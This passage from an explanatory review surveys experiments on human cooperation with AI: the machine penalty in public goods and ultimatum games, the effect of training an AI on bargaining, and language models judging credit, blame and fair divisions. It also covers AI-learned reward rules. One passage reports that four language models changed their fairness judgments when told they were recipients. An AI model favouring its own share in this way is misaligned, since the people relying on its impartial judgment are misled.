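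No group played with a human without conversation, so we can't tell whether chatting removed a penalty. Cooperating also didn't require concern for the AI, since a selfish participant who understood the scoring and how the AI played would have cooperated too. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round, mutual defection earned 17, and defecting against a cooperator earned 37. The AI roughly copied the participant's previous move. Against a partner that does this exactly, always cooperating earns 150 points over five rounds, the average game length, and always defecting earns 105.

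Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment never met the same partner twice, so they had no such reason to cooperate. The two results are consistent if people respond more readily to a machine's ability to reward and punish them than to its losses.

*Rewards and Punishments Help Humans Overcome Biases Against Cooperation Partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) also fits this reading. Nearly 2,000 people played a repeated public goods game. Letting players either reward or punish one another raised cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines, but it stayed lower than with partners they assumed to be human. Letting them do both eliminated this gap.

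### When other people may be using AI

AI can affect cooperation even when every player is human. Atella-Suri and Kube ran an online public goods game with 241 participants in groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens, worth €2 in total, and each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group.

The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Some knew that the same ban applied to everyone in their group, while others knew that some members were allowed to take advice from an AI. Contributions averaged 9.53 tokens in the first case and 7.39 in the second, a drop of 22%. The paper reports the difference as 29% because it divides by the lower number. The evidence is moderate, with a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test.

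The same people then played a game in which everyone's return depended on the lowest effort in the group. Effort fell from 12.62 to 10.40 hours out of 20. The researchers had expected it to rise, because an AI might help others see that everyone would do best if they all put in high effort.

People who thought that others might use AI felt less close to them, rating their closeness at about 5 instead of 6.2 on an 11-point scale. In the public goods game, they thought that others would consider a lower contribution appropriate. But their predictions of what others would actually give barely changed, and about the same proportion would give nothing regardless of what others did, so fear of free-riding doesn't fully explain the results.

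Resentment of an unequal rule might also have lowered contributions. The researchers told participants that a rule bound them but not necessarily the others, which might have had the same effect if the rule had been about something other than AI. A group in which one member had access to a calculator or a human adviser would help separate these effects.

Depending on the model, people would have had reason to worry about the advice itself. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant what to do in the public goods game, it recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 runs. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54 runs and nothing in 43.

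Other studies found no effect of AI involvement on cooperation. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a 2025 study by Shen and co-authors in which giving one player an AI assistant did not significantly change overall cooperation, although unassisted players saw their assisted partners as colder and more competitive. In mixed groups where players saw only anonymous totals, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation was predicted by the group's behaviour rather than by whether partners were labelled human or AI. In a student thesis, Smith found that knowing about an AI opponent did not significantly change contributions in a public goods game. People tended to free-ride on generous players, whether human or AI.

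### Effort beside an AI teammate

Contributing tokens takes no work, so these games may not predict how hard people try in a mixed team. Winter (2025), in *Performance in Human-AI Teams*, proposes that people feel less commitment to an AI teammate, meaning less moral and social obligation to do their part. In an online experiment, 1,988 people solved arithmetic problems, first competing individually against a human or AI opponent, then alongside a human or AI teammate against other teams. Finally, they could let their teammate take over both rounds.

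This design helps distinguish low commitment from low trust. A person who thinks the AI is bad at arithmetic should be reluctant to delegate to it, while someone who trusts it but feels no obligation may delegate or work less hard. In describing the data, Winter reports lower performance in the competitive setting but gives no effect size. A second experiment, with 214 people in a Warsaw laboratory, used a visual counting task to test whether the drop depends on teammates' results being linked.

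A TU Berlin study, *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. Each member of an online team had a section of a task, and participants could see their teammates' sections and step in to help. All the teammates were algorithms that behaved the same way, but some participants saw them labelled as artificial and others saw human-like cues.

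Participants put about a third less effort into making up for their teammates when those teammates seemed human. The difference appeared both under fixed pay and when teams competed, so a financial incentive to win can't account for it. Getu and colleagues explain it with a model in which people get less non-monetary benefit from helping a teammate they perceive as human. People may, for example, expect human colleagues to take care of their own sections, or worry that stepping in would be rude.

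The result is consistent with the machine penalty. Giving points to a machine benefits the machine at most, while covering for its mistakes gets the team's work done. People could care little about an AI teammate's payoff and still willingly do its work. That would be a problem for a team that relied on the AI to reduce its workload.

Working with an AI can also lower people's effort. Atella-Suri and Kube describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua and co-authors in which an automated teammate reduced trust and effort and caused more coordination failures, even though it performed better than the human workers.

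### Bargaining while training an AI

People sometimes give up money to influence how an AI will treat others. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Participants decided whether to accept offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers.

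WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts between $1 and $6. Participants who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, giving up money to teach it to be fair. They did so whether or not they stood to benefit from the trained AI, and many continued after the training ended.

A rejection can therefore punish the player who made the offer or teach a future one. Suppose a participant would normally accept $2 out of $10 but turns it down while training an AI. A developer who assumes the rejection reflects the participant's usual preferences will overestimate how much the participant dislikes low offers. But a developer who wants an AI that makes fair offers may still be happy with the result, since the participant has shown how they want it to behave.

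The reason for the change is less clear. A later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), contrasts an intuitive response to social norms with a deliberate attempt to gain from the training. The difference matters to developers because people who deliberate about their influence could also teach an AI to favour them.

### Who receives the AI's share?

A human and a machine partner can have identical payoffs in a game even though the money goes to different places. In Wang and colleagues' game, defecting against a cooperating partner raises the participant's earnings from 70 to 80 points and cuts the partner's from 70 to 10. If the partner is human, people's combined earnings fall from 140 to 90. If the partner is a machine whose points are worth nothing to anyone, only the participant's earnings count, and they rise from 70 to 80. A participant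 who expects cooperation and cares about other people as much as themselves should therefore cooperate with the human and defect against the machine.

| Experiment | Where the AI's share goes |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Apparently nobody, since only participants' points become money |
| Ultimatum game in a brain-imaging study | The laboratory's funds |
| Dvorak and co-authors | A person for whom the AI decides |
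| Atella-Suri and Kube | Human group members, whom the AI only advises |

In the ultimatum game in *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, participants knew that a computer's winnings would go back to the laboratory's general funds. Rejecting a low offer would punish a greedy person, but when the offer comes from the computer, rejecting it leaves the laboratory with more money. If the computer offers 10% of $16, the laboratory keeps $14.40 if the participant accepts and the full $16 if the participant rejects the offer.

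This may be part of the reason people reject fewer unfair offers from computers, a pattern noted in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. People may accept these offers only because there is nobody to punish, so their acceptance isn't evidence of kindness towards the machine.

But the lack of a person to receive the AI's payoff doesn't explain the whole penalty. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak et al., 2025), an AI made decisions for a human player, either because the player had delegated to it or because of a random draw. In all five games, which tested trust, cooperation, coordination and fairness, participants made choices that lowered payoffs when they faced the AI. i-HLS's *Study: People Cooperate Less When They Know AI Is Involved* reports that more than 3,500 people took part and that the penalty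 appeared even though a real person benefited from the outcome. Atella-Suri and Kube point out that the penalty did not appear when participants were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI.

How people treat a machine still depends on who receives its earnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), cited by Anwar and Georgalos, varied what happened to the money. People cared more about the machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a human would receive the money than when they knew that nobody would. Their concern was weak when the instructions didn't say. Some of the penalty in experiments that don't name a recipient may therefore come from participants assuming that nobody gets the money.

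At work, an AI agent's share of a reward usually belongs to somebody, such as the colleague who launched the agent or the company that sells it. People might treat an agent that earns money for a colleague differently from one that earns it for a large technology firm. An experiment to test this would need to keep the agent and the game the same and change only the named owner.

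## Can AI judge or set a division that people find fair?

A company could ask an AI system to judge who deserves a bonus or to set the rule for dividing one. In both cases, knowing what people consider fair would help. The axioms behind the Shapley value describe this only partly, because people follow some of them and break others.

### How people divide a reward

d'Eon and Larson asked online workers to divide 60 pieces of gold among three fictional characters, Alice, Bob and Charlie, who had played a video game together. A table listed what each character, and each pair, could have earned without the others. The workers had nothing to gain from the division. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 75 participants in one experiment and 74 in another.

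Participants mostly respected symmetry. When two characters added the same amount to every group, 87% of the divisions paid them equally. Few participants respected the null player axiom. In one game, Alice could earn 40 alone, Bob could earn 20, and Charlie added nothing to any group. The Shapley value gives Charlie nothing, but across four games of this kind, only 11% of divisions gave the null player nothing. Many participants gave the null player 5, 10 or 15 pieces, or an equal share of 20.

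They also broke additivity. Suppose each character could earn 5 more alone, while the earnings of the pairs and the whole team stay the same. The change treats everyone alike and adds nothing to the total, so under the Shapley axioms the division should not change. Participants kept it the same in only 58% of comparisons, and even that was mostly because some of them always chose equal shares. The experiment could not test efficiency, because participants had to hand out all 60 pieces before submitting an answer.

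What each character could earn alone had a surprisingly large influence on how participants divided the reward. In one game, Alice could earn 10 alone and the others nothing. Alice and Bob could earn 40 together, Bob and Charlie 20, and Alice and Charlie 10. The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob 25 each, because Bob's larger contribution to groups makes up for earning nothing alone. But in games like this, most participants' divisions lay between an equal split and giving everything to Alice. They may have been using a shortcut, since solo earnings are easy to read from a table and marginal contributions have to be calculated.

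An earlier experiment by de Clippel and Rozen suggested that people mix an equal split with the Shapley value, but nobody in its games could earn anything alone. When solo earnings varied, such mixtures no longer described most people's choices.

A weaker principle fit the divisions much better: a character who never adds less than another to any group should not receive less. Between 89% and 96% of divisions satisfied this condition, which rules out some divisions but leaves many others possible. At least a third of participants in the first experiment chose an equal split in every game. One worker explained that online players usually share loot evenly, so people might divide the proceeds of a business deal differently.

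### Do language models assign credit as people do?

In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues used a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. A contestant's strength is the most force they can apply, and their effort is the fraction of that strength they use. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 read 55 scenarios and scored each contestant's credit or blame from 0 to 10. In a second experiment, the models awarded bonuses on the same scale. The researchers compared the scores with people's answers from earlier studies.

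In one scenario, both contestants have a strength of 5 and the box weighs 5. A uses 20% of their strength and B uses 60%. They apply forces of 1 and 3, a total of 4, so the box stays on the ground. The table shows the blame under three rules, scaled from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Blame for A | Blame for B |
|---|---|---|
| Force: less blame for applying more | 9 | 7 |
| Effort: less blame for trying harder | 8 | 4 |
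| Effort combined with what each could have done | 7.1 | 3.9 |

Under the last rule, a contestant's blame depends on whether they could have changed the result by trying harder. With B's effort unchanged, the lift would have succeeded if A had used at least 40% of their strength, and 76% of the higher effort levels open to A meet that threshold. B needed to use at least 80%, a threshold met by 53% of the higher levels open to B. A contestant's blame is also lower if the other could easily have made the lift succeed.

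A gets more blame under all three rules, but the gap is smallest under the force rule. The rules differ more clearly when two contestants apply the same force. Suppose C has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, while D has a strength of 5 and uses 60%. Both apply a force of 3, so the force rule gives them equal bonuses, but the effort rule gives D twice as much as C.

In cases like this, the models gave both contestants similar scores, while people gave more credit and larger bonuses to the weaker contestant who tried harder. The bonuses people gave correlated with effort at 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes, while GPT-4's correlated with force at 0.81 and 0.95. The rule that combined effort with what each contestant could have done best matched people's judgments of blame and credit.

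Checking only whether a model's scores resemble people's would have missed much of this. GPT-4's credit scores correlated with people's at 0.90, but its blame scores correlated at only 0.46. The models tested are old and all from OpenAI, and newer ones may judge differently.

Rewarding effort is not always the better policy. Xiang and colleagues told everyone exactly how strong each contestant was and how hard they tried, but an employer usually sees neither, and a customer may care only about the result. Still, if a model awards bonuses based on output while the team expects effort to count, a struggling colleague who worked hard will probably feel cheated.

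People also judge differently when they share responsibility for the result. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents running Llama-3.3-70B. Working in pairs, they chose how far to go for food. Going further brought larger rewards but a higher risk of attack. After each outcome, both partners rated their own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

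On average, people claimed 0.081 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. For the agents the difference was 0.031, so they were less self-serving. When the pair failed, people placed extra blame on whoever had chosen the riskier option. The agents gave the riskier choice less weight after failures than after successes.

How an agent assigned responsibility also revealed little about how it would treat its partner. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome tended to be less self-serving in their judgements, but among agents this link disappeared after the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. The researchers tested only one model, and gave the agents personalities that may have made their behaviour more rigid.

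### Finding a fair division is harder than recognising one

Goods that people value differently are harder to divide than money. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three items. One person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the other at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third item and the second person gets the first, the division is equal at 35 each, but no one gets the second item. If the first person instead gets the first item and the second person gets the other two, they receive 45 and 65, which is less equal but better for both.

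The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in a series of such problems. People in an earlier experiment had often chosen the most equal outcome, but the models rarely did unless that outcome also left nobody preferring someone else's bundle. When money was available to make the outcome more equal, only GPT-4o made much use of it.

But GPT-4o and Claude consistently chose the most equal outcome when the researchers gave them a list of possible divisions. Their earlier answers may therefore have reflected difficulty finding an equal division as much as a different view of fairness. A program could generate the options and let a model choose among them. A model with no share in the result would be a wiser choice, because all four models answered differently when told that they were one of the recipients, while people's answers did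 not change significantly.

### Letting people vote on a learned rule

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to find a rule that people would vote for. Four people play an investment game. One player receives 10 coins each round, and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Players decide how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A rule then divides the fund among them.

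Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and three standard rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | What determines the payout | Rich player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, all get the same | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

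The strict egalitarian rule lets people free-ride, and contributions under it fell over time. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to free-ride but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards players for what they give relative to what they could have given, which is very close to rewarding effort in the box-lifting task. But the rich player in the example gets back only half of what they put in. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone.

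The researchers developed the new rule in a cycle:

1. They recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them.
2. They gave these simulated players a formula for voting, based on how people had voted in pilot studies.
3. A reinforcement learning system adjusted its rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against a rival.
4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to use in a final, paid set of rounds.
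5. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

The chance that a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

where a and b are the player's total payouts under the two rules, divided by the number of coins the player receives each round. If A pays one round's coins more in total, the player votes for it about 80% of the time.

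The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It won a majority against every alternative:

| Alternative | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People trained as referees | 62.4% |

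The liberal egalitarian rule was the learned rule's closest competitor. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins each, the learned rule won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, and there was no reliable difference between the two. The human referees had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less to contributions than the learned rule did, and paid too little to poorer players who gave generously.

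Koster and colleagues found that the best predictor of a player's vote was how much they had earned relative to their starting coins. A majority may therefore choose a rule because its members benefit, and three poorer players could easily choose one that burdens a single rich player. D'Eon and Larson collected divisions from impartial participants, so those divisions measure something different from these votes.

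When starting coins were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid mainly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone had less to share, and the rule lost the vote. The majority needed the rich player's contributions, so it had a reason to treat that player reasonably well. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection. Koster and colleagues suggest building safeguards for minorities into the training objective, much as laws protect them in a democracy.

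### Sharing a resource that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new coins each round regardless of what happened before. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a common pool that people can exhaust. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a manager allocates units to four players, who decide how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but a pool that falls to zero never recovers.

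If the manager hands out the whole pool, the players have to return 1/1.4, or 71%, of it to keep it full. Together they can keep about 57 units a round indefinitely. The researchers again trained an AI manager on simulated players, this time to maximise the total that players kept. They compared it with an equal division, a division in proportion to what each player last returned, and an even mixture of the two. Forty groups of people played under each rule.

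| Rule | Games lasting 40 rounds | Games lasting 40 rounds with all four players active | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI manager | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules means little, because most pools collapsed and nobody earned much. The proportional rule kept more pools going, but a player who returned nothing then received nothing, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded. Often only one player was left to maintain the pool. Under the AI manager, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule.

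The AI manager divided a large pool roughly equally but gave more of a small pool to players who had returned more. It excluded players who returned too little, usually for only one to five rounds, and then offered them a generous amount to bring them back.

From this behaviour, the researchers derived a rule simple enough to explain. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

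w = (units in the pool / 200)²²

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. When it is 95% full, about a third of it goes out in equal shares, and at 90%, only a tenth does. In a new experiment, this rule produced about as much total surplus as the AI manager, with less inequality. A retrained AI manager later produced more surplus than the rule, but again with more inequality.

Players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand than the retrained manager, and said they would rather play under it again. But the researchers explained the simple rule to the players who used it, and told the other players only that the manager's goal was for everyone to make as much money as possible. So we can't tell whether players preferred the rule itself or having an explanation.

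In a successor study, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) move the problem to networks in which each individual shares several local pools with their neighbours. They found that equal division drove cooperation close to zero. Proportional division kept about half the population cooperating, but with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few individuals have many connections, a learned rule brought almost everyone to cooperate, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

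Oin and colleagues then derived a simpler rule that took account of each individual's position in the network. It protected individuals with few connections from running out of resources, rewarded those with a moderate number for contributing, and limited how much the best connected could accumulate. The study had no human participants, and its simulated individuals followed a standard formula for changing strategy. We don't yet know whether people would cooperate under such a rule, or accept being treated differently because of their connections.

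### Gaming a popular rule

A rule that people understand and like may be easy to exploit. Suppose the common pool is full and the simple rule gives each player 50 units. Three players return 48 each and keep 2, while the fourth keeps all 50. The 144 returned units grow to more than 200, so the pool is full again and the fourth player gets another 50. If the three had returned only 36 each, the pool would have fallen to about 151, and the fourth player would have received almost nothing next time. Under this rule, a free-rider therefore loses out only when the others don't make up for what the free-rider keeps.

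Rules based on the fraction contributed have a different weakness. They require someone to know what each player could have given. In the investment game, the experimenter knows this because they hand out the coins. If the rich player in the earlier example could hide 5 of their 10 coins, their contribution of 5 would look like everything they had. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, their payout would rise from 2.5 to 4.4 coins, at the others' expense. Firms dividing the income from a joint project could similarly understate how much computing power they had.

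Evidence is limited on whether people learn to exploit such rules. When groups played three games in a row, their total surplus grew from the first game to the third under the retrained AI manager but fell under the proportional rule. This is encouraging, but players had only one session to look for weaknesses and no detailed description of how the manager worked.

The stakes were also small. In the common-pool game, each player's share of the sustainable surplus was about 14 units a round, worth 11 pence, so even five rounds of exclusion would cost less than 60 pence. People may tolerate exclusion in a game but not when it affects their wages. The participants in both of Koster's studies were online workers in the United Kingdom and the United States, and those in d'Eon and Larson's were in the United States. People elsewhere may have different ideas of fairness.

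### Who gets which task

A division of tasks can feel unfair even when the pay is equal. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, had a simulated robot assign tasks in a virtual bakery. Participants decorated cookies either by dragging whole letters into place, which was easy, or by filling in small squares, which was slow. They believed their teammate was another person, but it was a software agent.

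The first version of the robot's fair rule tried to balance teammates' skill contributions and their chances to do work they liked. A simulation predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7, but the six participants rated the rule 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for a rule that considered only output. The most capable participants disliked losing the tasks they were best at. In earlier research, people outside the team had judged this kind of balancing fair, so opinions may depend on whether the result affects the person judging it.

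The researchers therefore replaced it with a measure based on equity:

equity score = (tasks done, weighted by how much the person likes them) / (total skill)

A division is fair by this measure when both teammates have the same score, so a more skilled person should get more of the work they enjoy. The average participant in the second study was much better at letters but strongly preferred squares. For someone with those average ratings, eight rounds of letters give a score of about 0.5, and four rounds of each task give about 3.6. The new rule put 70% of its weight on output and 30% on making the scores equal.

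Seven people tried it. Under the output-only rule, they spent all eight rounds on the task they did best, and their teammate never did the task it was best at. The new rule divided those rounds 4.4 to 3.6. Teams decorated an average of 14.5 cookies under the new rule, compared with 16.3 under the output-only rule. Participants rated the new rule much higher for taking account of their preferences (5.14 versus 3.71), but their overall fairness ratings were almost identical (5.00 versus 4.86). When the researchers asked four of them which robot they would choose next time, two chose each robot.

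Chang and colleagues did not run statistical tests because they had so few participants. The output-only rule always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. In the second study, participants knew what each robot took into account, which may explain some of the higher ratings.

The study also leaves out the less capable teammate's opinion, because that teammate was software. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Claure and co-authors in which weaker players thought it unfair to be limited to playing 25% of the time, while stronger players thought it fair. Both groups considered a 33% limit fair.
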